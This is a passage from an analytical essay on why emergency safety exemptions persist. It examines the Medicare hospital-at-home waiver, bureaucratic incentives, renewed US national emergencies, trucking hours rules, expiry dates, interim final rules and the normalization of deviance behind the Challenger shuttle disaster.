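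Other organizations also adjusted, as one would expect from Pierson's account. An executive at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, told TechTarget that more private insurers began to cover home hospital care after the waiver and often copied its conditions. Companies such as the electronics retailer Best Buy expanded into the business. By September 2025, more than 140 organizations, including technology vendors, had signed a letter asking Congress to extend the waiver for five years, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hospitals and tech leaders push Congress for a five-year extension* (2025). The American Medical Association, for which Henry writes, claimed the eventual extension as one of its lobbying victories.

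If the waiver expired, hospitals would have to bring their home patients back to the wards at once, and the Mass General Brigham executive said his organization had no ready way to create the extra beds. This disruption is the cost of moving back in the model, although patients bear some of it.

### Whether the patients were safe

The best evidence that the old rule was unnecessary would be that similar patients do as well at home as on a ward. The early figures were encouraging but had no comparison group. *Initial Findings From an Acute Hospital Care at Home Waiver Initiative*, a CMS study by Adams, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), reported that 38 of 11,159 patients (0.34 per cent) died unexpectedly, and most of those deaths were related to COVID-19, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But hospitals had chosen patients they thought they could treat safely at home.

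Congress had ordered a fuller study when it first extended the waiver. In September 2024 CMS reported that home patients generally had lower death rates than comparable inpatients and cost Medicare less in the 30 days after discharge. But hospitals had used their own criteria to select patients, and CMS (2024) said this made it hard to conclude that the programme had lowered Medicare spending overall. The agency also said that settling the questions about quality and cost might take "significantly more time and capacity", according to Fierce Healthcare's *At-home hospital care popular with patients and clinicians*.

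Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes Associated With Hospital at Home vs Traditional Inpatient Stay*, tried to deal with the selection problem by using Medicare claims from 2021 and 2022 to match 4,174 patients treated at home with 11,697 inpatients who had similar diagnoses, ages and medical histories. During their stay, 0.4 per cent of the home patients died, compared with 3.6 per cent of the inpatients, and 3.5 per cent of the home patients needed intensive care, compared with 7.9 per cent of the inpatients. About 11 per cent of each group returned to hospital within 30 days, with no significant difference. Median spending from admission to 30 days after discharge was $16,262 for home patients and $17,424 for inpatients.

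The difference in deaths is too large to take at face value, because it would mean that staying at home prevented almost nine in ten deaths. Vakkalanka and colleagues also used the claims to estimate each group's risk of death, and the two estimates were nearly the same, at 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. Something the claims do not record probably explains much of the gap. Doctors can see how ill someone looks and whether a relative is at home to help, and they can keep the patients they are worried about on the ward.

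Randomized trials avoid this problem because chance decides who goes home. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* reports that a review of programmes treating older people at home instead of admitting them found little to no difference in deaths within six months. In one trial, 7 per cent of home patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 23 per cent of hospital patients. Home care is therefore probably about as safe as a ward for patients whom doctors consider suitable, and it may have other advantages. The evidence does not show that hospitals can do without on-site nurses for other patients, and Congress has not allowed them to.

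### Lock-in or justified retention

Some of what hospitals stood to lose did not depend on their investment. In the model, a firm that has moved would pay πB − πA + s, and the πB − πA part would remain even if moving cost nothing. Hospitals gain from the move itself because Medicare pays inpatient rates for care at home, and because a freed bed can go to another patient, perhaps one who brings in more revenue. In the trial with fewer readmissions, home care also cost 38 per cent less to deliver, though a later pilot found a saving of only 5 per cent. If hospitals can keep much of the saving, they have good reason to lobby for the waiver even if they have spent little on it.

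The timing also suggests that demand came before investment. In October 2020, a month before the home programme began, the American Hospital Association was already urging CMS to continue its pandemic flexibilities. Mayo had started treating patients at home that July and Mass General Brigham had begun years earlier, and both wanted Medicare to pay for it.

Many of the later hospitals used the waiver little and may have invested little. Of the 313 hospitals with waivers in Vakkalanka and colleagues' data, only 68 had treated the study's minimum of twelve older Medicare patients at home. Eleven of those 68 accounted for about half of the group's home admissions. The model would predict strong lobbying from those eleven, but a hospital that had hardly used its waiver would lose little by returning to the old rule.

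Hospital groups told Congress that the short extensions were discouraging investment, since few hospitals would build a programme that might be illegal in a few months. If they were right, s stayed lower than it would have been under a long extension, and the waiver's survival counts against lock-in as the main explanation. The evidence of safety and the lack of organized opposition probably mattered more. Digital Health Insights mentions unions worried about staff burnout and watchdog groups worried about quality and fraud, but they did not win over any member of the House.

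Lock-in probably had more effect on how Congress renewed the waiver. Because a lapse would send patients back to full wards, lawmakers could not easily let the rule return while they waited for better data. They put all five extensions into laws that funded the government. The hospitals' dependence on the waiver made another extension the safe choice at each deadline, including those before CMS had answered its own questions about cost.

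Keeping the waiver is therefore mostly justified on safety for the patients hospitals select now, while the case on cost remains open. The safety case could weaken as programmes grow, because a hospital that has built a command centre needs patients to fill it and may begin to send home people it would once have kept on the ward. The House bill required CMS to collect data on deaths, readmissions, transfers and nurse staffing, which could reveal this. But hospitals that were waiting for a long extension before investing now have one. If they build programmes, restoring the old rule in 2030 will cost more than it would have in 2025, whatever the data show.

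## Agencies that keep the power to waive rules

The policy-maker in Coate and Morris's model keeps an exemption because a firm pays him to. An agency may also keep an exemption that nobody lobbies for, because keeping it suits the agency's officials. Once the ferry ministry has suspended hull inspections, its officials can decide which operators must still inspect and on what conditions, and they may like having that choice. They may also fear complaints if they give it up, or find it easier to sign another extension than to explain why the emergency is over.

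### Budgets and discretion

The best-known economic theory of self-interested officials comes from William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to maximize its budget, because pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with it. The legislature knows how much it values the bureau's work but not what the work costs. The bureau can therefore make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a fixed amount of work for a fixed sum.

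Suppose each hull inspection costs $6,000, and the value of one more inspection falls steadily from $10,000 for the first to nothing for the hundredth. Society does best with 40 inspections, which are worth $320,000 and cost $240,000. The inspectorate offers 80 for $480,000, which is what 80 inspections are worth. The legislature does no worse than it would with no inspections, so it accepts. In general, if Q inspections are worth aQ − bQ² and each costs c, the best number is (a − c)/2b. The inspectorate supplies twice that, (a − c)/b, if c is at least half of a. If c is lower, it stops at a/2b, where its budget peaks.

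Under Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy, inspectorates would usually have a reason to oppose safety exemptions, so the theory does not explain why exemptions persist. An inspectorate funded to carry out inspections loses work when the ministry suspends them, so it should push for the old rule to return. It would defend an exemption only if running it brought in more money than enforcing the rule did.

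Niskanen later accepted that officials care less about the total budget than about the part they can spend as they like. The political scientist James Q. Wilson went further in *Bureaucracy* (1989), arguing that agency heads often prefer autonomy to money. Wilson's argument fits waivers better, because an official who can waive a rule can ask firms for something in return. FSIS, for example, required chicken plants to submit worker-safety data to keep their waivers.

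### Blame

Another political scientist, R. Kent Weaver, argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The same may be true of the officials who answer to politicians.

In the earlier ferry example, skipping inspections adds an average of 0.4 deaths a year. If a sinking kills 100 people, that amounts to one more sinking every 250 years on average. A minister who serves for three years has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being in office when it happens. But if the operators have sold their spare ferries, restoring inspections will leave passengers stranded within weeks, and they will know whom to blame. A minister who wants to avoid blame extends the exemption, even if the inspections are worth more than they cost.

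However, economists more often use blame to explain why regulators are too strict. They argue that the FDA approves drugs too slowly because the public blames it when an approved drug kills patients, but seldom when patients die waiting for a good one. Both arguments can be true if officials fear whichever harm the public can trace to them. During a shortage, that harm is the lack of supplies, and after supplies recover it may be an accident under the exemption. Officials trying to avoid blame would then end exemptions soon after the shortage, unless ending them would cause a new one, as it might have with hospital care at home.

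Officials may also renew an exemption because ending it takes more work. They can extend it just by saying that conditions are not yet back to normal, but to end it they may have to prove that normal conditions have returned. Firms may dispute the evidence, as drug compounders did when the FDA declared drug shortages over.

### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

American presidents have kept emergency powers for decades, despite a law Congress wrote to prevent this. *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* (Little, 2025) recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four old national emergencies still in force. Franklin Roosevelt declared one in March 1933, when he closed the banks to stop a run on deposits. Harry Truman declared another in December 1950 for the Korean War, and later presidents used it to fight in Vietnam. Richard Nixon declared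 the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971.

The committee's work followed a dispute over Cambodia. When Senator Frank Church tried to cut off money for the war there, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned that the Pentagon could pay for operations under a Civil War-era law, still in force, that let the cavalry buy feed for its horses when funds ran out, according to The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*. Nobody had a full list of such powers. The committee had to search federal law on a database at an Air Force facility in Colorado, and it found more than 470, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025).

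The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the four emergencies and set limits on new ones. Under the Act, an emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). Congress must also consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but The Preamble reports that it has almost never done so. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by its own vote, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, as President Trump did in 2019 when both chambers voted to end his emergency at the southern border.

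The June 2026 edition of the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations. According to its notes, presidents had declared or renewed at least 47 of these within the previous year. For several others, it records neither a renewal nor an end. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest one still in force on 14 November 1979, in response to the seizure of American hostages in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. On 3 November 2026, President Trump extended the emergency for another year because, according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), relations "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements.

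Renewing seems easier than stopping here, since the whole notice runs to a few short paragraphs. Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under George W. Bush, wrote of the renewals of a sanctions order issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Even a missed deadline may change little. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the Brennan Center still lists it as in force.

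But presidents may renew an emergency because they want the policy it allows. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Little that the Iran emergency continues because the United States began its sanctions under it and still wants them. A president who considers sanctions useful and has no ordinary law that authorizes them would renew the emergency each year even if ending it were easy. The long list of renewals doesn't show whether presidents were acting on that motive, habit, or fear of blame.

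The Conference Board counted 52 emergencies in force in June 2025, but they are weak evidence about safety rules. All but three used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. Sanctions restrict what people may do, whereas a safety exemption lifts a restriction. Much of the burden of sanctions also falls on foreign governments, which have no vote in Congress.

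Several emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that relaxed domestic rules have ended. In September 2005 President Bush suspended a wage rule for federal construction in the area hit by Hurricane Katrina, and restored it eight weeks later. President Obama's 2009 declaration on H1N1 influenza let the health department waive some requirements for hospitals. The list shows no renewal, so under the Act the declaration lapsed after a year. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency on 10 April 2023. The energy emergency that President Trump declared in January 2025, under which agencies have shortened environmental reviews, may be an exception. He renewed it in January 2026, but it is too recent to tell whether it will outlast its purpose.

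### Truck drivers' hours

The best evidence against the bureaucratic explanation is that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, let a pandemic waiver end and then reduced its own emergency exemptions. American truck drivers carrying freight may normally drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and only within 14 hours of starting work. On 13 March 2020 the FMCSA lifted these limits for drivers delivering emergency supplies. According to PrePass, which sells weigh-station and toll services to truckers, the agency issued nine emergency declarations between 2020 and 2022 and changed the list of essential supplies over that time. It let the waiver expire in mid-October 2022, almost six months before the national emergency ended.

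FMCSA then changed what happens automatically in future emergencies. Under its old regulations, a declaration by a governor could free drivers bringing help from all the rules in parts 390 to 399 of the federal safety code, which cover driver qualifications and vehicle equipment as well as driving hours. FMCSA argued that most of those rules had nothing to do with getting relief to people. Its final rule, *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions*, appeared in October 2023:

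| Who declares the emergency | Automatic relief before | Automatic relief under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Parts 390 to 399, up to 30 days | Unchanged |
| A governor or FMCSA, for a region | Parts 390 to 399, up to 30 days | Driving hours only, up to 14 days |
| Local officials | Parts 390 to 399, up to 5 days | Driving hours only, up to 5 days |

In each case, the relief ends sooner if drivers are no longer providing emergency help. FMCSA first proposed five days for regional emergencies but set 14 in the final rule. A separate law still gives governors 30 days for heating oil shortages, which they can extend to 90. The final rule also narrows what counts as an emergency. Labour strikes and shortages of drivers or raw materials no longer qualify unless they immediately threaten human life and an authority declares an emergency. PrePass reports that FMCSA had found officials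 declaring some regional emergencies to help with seasonal shopping.

If FMCSA had found renewing this exemption easier than ending it, it could have kept renewing it, especially while the national emergency gave it a reason. The case is weaker evidence against the idea that agencies value discretion, because FMCSA gave up automatic exemptions but kept the power to grant others. Under the old regulations, a governor's declaration lifted federal safety rules without any decision by FMCSA. Now a trucking company that wants wider relief in a regional emergency has to ask the agency, which says it will consider such requests.

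This case is also consistent with blame avoidance. By October 2022 the worst pandemic shortages had passed, and FMCSA's job is to prevent truck crashes, so it could expect more criticism for a tired driver's crash than for a late delivery. Trucking companies also had little to lose, because drivers already had to follow the normal limits when they carried ordinary freight. An agency that had to take ferries out of service or end hospital care at home to restore its rule would have found the decision harder.

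### What agencies learned from their waivers

An agency can justify keeping or ending an exemption only if it has checked what the exemption did. In October 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 major agencies how they had used and assessed regulatory flexibilities, which include waivers, exemptions and relaxed enforcement. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), 23 had used flexibilities in response to the pandemic, and most had used several types more often than before. Fifteen had completed an assessment of at least one flexibility, and ten had used an assessment to make a decision, such as whether to change a flexibility.

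An agency could count among the 15 of 24 after assessing just one of the rules it had relaxed, even if it had relaxed dozens. At least eight agencies had used flexibilities without finishing any assessment. However, the survey took place in the middle of the pandemic, when some exemptions were too new to evaluate.

GAO also interviewed officials at five agencies, and several said their agencies had not assessed at least one of the flexibilities they discussed. Some said they were still busy responding to the pandemic, and others said the flexibilities were meant to be temporary. Skipping an assessment because an exemption is temporary makes sense if the exemption ends on time. If it doesn't, the agency has to decide whether to extend it without knowing whether it was safe, and the records it needs may not exist. An official in that position can more easily defend another extension than ending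 the exemption or making it permanent.

In its later pandemic waivers, FMCSA started to collect some of this information by requiring trucking companies to report on their use of the exemption. After the 2023 rule, it planned to ask the White House budget office for permission to require such reports in future emergencies.

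## Fading attention and expiry dates

An exemption can also outlast its emergency because nobody is thinking about it. Suppose the bridges have reopened, the ferry operators have neither lobbied nor sold their spare ferries, and the ministry's officials don't care about their power to waive inspections. Someone still has to draft the order that ends the exemption, answer objections and get it in front of a minister who is now busy with something else. If the ministry suspended inspections "until further notice", ferries will keep running without them until someone does this work. An order that suspended them until 30 June would make them compulsory again on 1 July, even if everyone at the ministry had forgotten about it.

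The legal default is what happens when nobody acts. An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends an exemption on a set date unless someone renews it, so the original rule returns by default. If exemptions persist mainly because of inattention, most of those with an expiry date should lapse and most of those without one should stay in force, whether or not they are good policy.

### Evidence from close referendums

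The best evidence that policies survive through inattention comes from American state referendums, which have little to do with emergencies. According to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. He checked whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force decades later.

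Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading. Freitas-Groff instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. He kept only votes that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. A proposal that won 50.4 per cent of the vote was about as popular as one that won 49.6 per cent, and bad weather on election day could have reversed either result. The method fits one line to the cases below the threshold and another to those above it, then estimates the effect of passing from the gap between the lines at the threshold. This works only if nothing else changes abruptly there. It would fail if campaigns could control the count closely enough to land just above 50 per cent.

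When a vote was close, passing raised the chance that the state had the policy 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies became law within the first few years or decades, after which the gap largely stopped narrowing.

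People who lose a close vote sometimes try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on land conservation. Municipalities later held about one extra referendum for every two that narrowly failed.

### Why attention seems to be the cause

Freitas-Groff tested several reasons why a policy might stay in place. He found no difference in persistence between policies with large and small effects, whether he used his own ratings or official cost forecasts, so neglect of minor policies probably doesn't explain why they last. Obsolete policies don't seem to explain it either, since states often repeal them and leaving them out made the estimated persistence larger. He also found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built up their own support, which counts against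 Pierson's account of how policies entrench themselves.

Rising and falling interest in a policy, which Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRiSS calls "time-varying political interest", fitted the data best. A proposal reaches the ballot when unusually many people care about it, so in most later years fewer people will, just as a cooler day usually follows an exceptionally hot one. Reopening the question takes money and effort that few people will spend in an ordinary year.

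Lack of attention can keep an unpopular policy in place for decades. Suppose most voters would now prefer to repeal a policy, but in any year there is only a 2 per cent chance that anyone cares enough to mount a campaign, and half of all campaigns succeed. The policy then has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year and about a 60 per cent chance of lasting another 50 years, even if most voters oppose it throughout.

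Freitas-Groff found some direct support for this explanation. Policies persisted less when they affected more people directly and when newspapers had covered the issue more before the election season. But the effect was modest, so much of the case for fading attention still rests on ruling out other explanations.

### How waivers differ from referendums

A referendum usually produces a law with no end date, but an agency can often withdraw a waiver with a signature. Voters also approve policies for reasons that may hold for decades, while the official reason for a waiver ends with the emergency. Both differences suggest that waivers should persist less than the policies Freitas-Groff studied.

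But a waiver may have received little attention in the first place. A close referendum usually follows a campaign with two sides, and some of the losers will remember it. The ferry ministry announces its waiver during a flood, when the news is about the bridges, and many passengers may never learn that inspections have stopped. Presidential executive orders are more like waivers than referendums are, since one official can issue or cancel them. Freitas-Groff mentions a study that found an even lower rate of repeal for these orders, though he notes that the study cannot show whether another president would have issued the same order anyway.

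Outcomes also differ for policies that lawmakers can adjust by degrees. Freitas-Groff studied taxes and bills in Congress and found signs that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. Lawmakers can adjust safety rules by degrees too, so the ferry dispute may be more likely to end in a weakened rule than in a permanent exemption.

Fading attention can also help lobbyists, because the operators still care about the exemption after passengers have forgotten about the inspections.

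### When the old rule returns by default

The pandemic offers a rough test, because governments gave their exemptions different defaults. In 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) limited the liquids that US airline passengers could carry on board to containers of 3.4 ounces. Early in the pandemic it allowed each passenger one 12-ounce bottle of hand sanitizer. The TSA tied this exception to the health department's declaration of a public health emergency, according to *The Fate of ‘Never Needed’ Regulations* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank that campaigned to make the pandemic waivers permanent. CEI notes that relying on the declaration spared the TSA months of public consultation it might otherwise have needed. When the emergency ended on 11 May 2023, the old limit came back.

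Doctors who treated patients in other states by video lost their exemption in the same way. Many states had waived the rule that a doctor must be licensed in the state where the patient is, but 42 states and the District of Columbia had ended the emergency declarations containing these waivers by 2022. Some patients now drive across a state line and talk to their doctor by phone from a car park. Forty states belong to a compact meant to simplify licensing, but each still issues its own licence, and CEI quotes an estimate that getting all 50 would cost a doctor about $90,000.

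These waivers ended even though they were popular with the patients who used them. CEI complains that many rules returned "with little debate", including medical paperwork requirements and limits on where ambulances could operate. CEI's *What happened to never-needed regulations* advises reformers to stop relying on emergency declarations and to seek permanent changes through Congress or ordinary rulemaking. CEI wanted the waivers to last, so it has little reason to exaggerate how many lapsed. But it also says that nobody has fully tallied which of the more than 800 loosened rules have returned.

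CEI proposes to reverse the default, so that a waived federal rule would return only after the agency had invited public comments and weighed costs and benefits. Congress would then have 60 legislative days to block it. Waiving a rule would require none of this. The ferry ministry could suspend inspections in an afternoon but would need months to bring them back, and if it lost interest halfway, the exemption would stay. The proposal would protect telemedicine waivers that deserve to survive, but also exemptions that nobody has examined.

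The rules on takeaway alcohol show that an exemption with defenders can survive its expiry date. Some states gave their suspensions expiry dates that did not depend on the emergency. Colorado's ran until 2025, and in May 2024 the governor signed a law that made it permanent. By mid-2024, 29 states and the District of Columbia permanently allowed takeaway alcohol, and another five allowed it temporarily. CEI argues that Colorado's later date gave lawmakers time to hear from satisfied customers. Restaurants also had money at stake. In Pennsylvania, alcohol distributors and their allies in the legislature ended the suspension in 2021, but restaurants and manufacturers helped win a version of it back in 2024. Like the hospitals that won repeated extensions for care at home, they could overcome a default against them.

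### What the FDA did at the deadline

An end date can also force an agency to decide what it wants to keep. The FDA (2023) said that most of its COVID-19 guidance documents, which tell firms how the agency will apply its rules, were meant to last only as long as the public health emergency. Before the emergency ended, the agency went through all 72. BakerHostetler's *FDA Announces Impact of Ending COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2023) gives the results:

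| What the FDA decided | Documents |
|---|---|
| End with the emergency | 22 |
| Continue for 180 days | 22 |
| Keep for longer, with revisions | 24 |
| No change, because they never depended on the emergency | 4 |

The FDA extended 46 documents that would otherwise have lapsed. Inattention doesn't explain these extensions, since someone had to choose each document. But the 46 documents can't be counted as 46 safety exemptions. They included advice on developing COVID-19 drugs and on evaluating drug factories remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *Status of FDA COVID-19 related guidance documents in the post-COVID era*.

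The four documents that did not depend on the emergency stay in effect indefinitely. The University of Minnesota's *Public Health Emergency to Expire* noted that the end of the emergency also did not affect the FDA's emergency use authorizations. These let companies supply vaccines, tests and treatments without full approval, and they rest on a separate declaration. One exemption could therefore lapse by default while another from the same crisis continued, since officials had relied on different laws.

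### Rules issued without prior comment

A US agency that wants to change a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final rule. It can skip the first two steps if it finds, for "good cause", that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It often does this with an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. It typically promises to answer significant comments in a later final rule.

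Despite its name, an interim final rule does not generally expire. Unless the rule or a statute sets an end date, it stays in force until the agency replaces or withdraws it. If the ferry ministry used such a rule to remove the inspection requirement, it would need a second rule to restore the requirement, and might have to hold the full consultation it skipped the first time.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. All were "major" rules, broadly those with the largest economic effects. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them (71 per cent), and most of the rest relied on other exceptions or on laws that required the agency to skip consultation. When the count includes 12 similar rules that take effect unless someone objects, agencies issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared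 with ten or fewer in a normal year. Agencies issued 55 of the rules in response to the pandemic.

Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules and received some on 109. But they issued final rules for only 52, leaving 64 (55 per cent) without one. When they issued a final rule, they nearly always discussed the comments. An agency may have had good reason to stop at the interim rule if the comments raised nothing important. But the figure also fits with agencies losing interest in finishing a rule once the urgency has passed.

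The 64 are not a count of emergency exemptions that never ended. Thirty of the 116 rules set terms for pandemic loans to small businesses, which the government stopped making in 2021, and many others dealt with matters such as student loans or health insurance. Some also set their own limits, as when the health department temporarily relaxed Medicare and Medicaid requirements in April 2020. Agencies may still issue final versions of the newest rules.

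Because they acted quickly, agencies also lacked information they would need for a later review. They reported expected costs and benefits for only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules (33 per cent), compared with 93 per cent of the interim rules issued before and after the emergency. The loan rules account for much of this gap.

The good cause exception may now become a way to repeal rules when there is no emergency. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify regulations that might be unlawful, and in April he told them to finalize repeals without public comment where the exception allows it. GAO says the long-term effect is not yet known. A repeal has no expiry date, so an agency that later wanted the old rule back would ordinarily have to propose it again.

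### How much an expiry date does

The effect of an expiry date depends on how readily officials renew the exemption. Suppose the ferry exemption expires every year. If officials renew it half the time, its chance of lasting ten years is about one in a thousand. That chance rises to 35 per cent if they renew it 90 per cent of the time, and to 90 per cent if they renew it 99 per cent of the time. An exemption with no expiry date and a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year also has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Renewal by habit can therefore cancel almost all the benefit of an expiry date, as may have happened with the national emergencies that American presidents continue every year.

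The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the pandemic emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies in *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (Good Authority, 2020). More than 90 per cent of the countries had included expiry dates, which ranged from seven days in New Zealand to two years in the United Kingdom, with most between 15 days and three months. Nearly all the countries had extended their orders by June 2020, New Zealand at least seven times and Spain every 15 days.

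Swiney was writing early in the pandemic, when governments had an obvious reason to renew their orders, so the extensions are weak evidence of whether the orders outlasted their purpose. Spain let its order end on 21 June, three weeks after her article appeared, though it declared a new one when infections rose that autumn. The orders also restricted movement and gatherings, so the public felt them every day. Swiney argues that expiry dates work together with independent watchdogs, such as the human rights groups that tracked the orders and pressed governments to keep to their deadlines. For the ferries, a passenger group or a union would have to do that.

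Expiry dates are also less useful against lobbying than against inattention. The operators know the date well in advance and can time their campaign for it, while passengers may not know that the ministry is about to make a decision.

The requirements for renewing an exemption may matter more than how often it expires. Spain's government needed a parliamentary vote for each extension, so opponents had a regular chance to object. An American president can continue a national emergency by publishing a notice. The FDA extended its 22 guidance documents for another 180 days without first asking for comments, though it said it would consider any it received, according to National Law Review's *Status of FDA’s COVID-19 Guidance Documents When Public Health Emergency Expires* (2023). If the ferry ministry can renew its exemption by notice, a shorter deadline may only lead it to publish more notices.

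## Uneventful years and near misses read as proof of safety

Officials deciding whether to renew an exemption usually ask what happened while it was in force. If no ferry has sunk since the ministry suspended hull inspections, another extension looks reasonable, and after ten years without a sinking the old rule may look like a waste of money. Even a near miss can help operators argue for an extension. If a ferry reaches port with a crack halfway through a hull plate, an inspector may conclude that it nearly sank, while the operator points out that the plate held.

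The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of such departures from a standard. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. Putty was there to shield the rings from heat, and the secondary ring was a backup for the primary one. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986). The original standard therefore allowed no damage to the rings.

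NASA had early warnings about the booster joints. In a 1977 test they opened under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but NASA kept it.

Vaughan found that the shuttle programme then went through the same five steps again and again. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became part of the case for accepting more. The Commission's records show four important rounds:

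| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Official acknowledgement | Reason for flying again | Next launch after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | None at the top-level review | Thiokol later blamed holes in the putty | STS-3, March 1982 |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | Thiokol filed a problem report | Erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring cut by 0.095 had still sealed in a test | 41-C, April 1984 |
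| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed several primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | The booster project's manager ordered a recap of all past erosion | The damage was consistent with earlier flights | 51-D, April 1985 |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring behind it lost 0.032 | A formal launch constraint | A leak test at too low a pressure had missed the faulty seal | 51-F, July 1985 |

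The 1984 review replaced the standard of no damage with a limit of 0.090 inches, about 5 per cent less than the damage a ring had survived in the laboratory.

A year later, after 51-C, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found that hot gas had got past the first of two rings and blackened the grease between them. In its 18-page analysis for the next flight, Thiokol warned that cold made such leaks more likely. The version that reached NASA's top-level review was one page long and did not mention the cold. It called the risk acceptable because the gas reached the rings only briefly, because each joint had a second ring, and because of the review before 41-C. But NASA had officially decided in December 1982 that it could not count on the second ring.

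The erosion on 51-B was nearly twice the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. The remedy was to raise the pressure of the leak test, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings before launch. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let in jets of hot gas. The nozzle joints had shown damage on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. Engineers at both organizations knew that the test could cause damage, and they accepted the damage to be sure that each ring worked.

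The physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these approvals in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. On 51-C, a ring had eroded to a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to the depth of a full radius, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Because the builders had designed the beam not to crack, the bridge had no safety factor.

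Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had originally followed the FAA's practice, which required sample parts to run without failure for twice the life being certified and counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for flight, giving up the factor of two. It then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, and no blades had broken.

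### A launch constraint waived six times

After 51-B, Mulloy and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint on the boosters. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a problem this serious was supposed to hold up launches until engineers had solved it or had enough reason to believe it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a weaker requirement to the Commission, saying that a constraint meant presenting the new evidence before each flight and checking that it was still within "our experience base".

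He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights:

1. 51-F, 29 July 1985
2. 51-I, 27 August 1985
3. 51-J, 3 October 1985
4. 61-A, 30 October 1985
5. 61-B, 26 November 1985
6. 61-C, 12 January 1986

Like an expiry date, the constraint required a decision before every launch, and each time Mulloy chose to fly. On four of the six flights, gas again eroded a primary ring in a nozzle joint. The secondary rings did not erode again, so the flights also seemed to confirm that the new leak test had worked. Mulloy treated damage that was no worse than before as a reason to fly.

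Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had risen along with the damage. Mulloy agreed that this was true in the case where the primary ring had failed.

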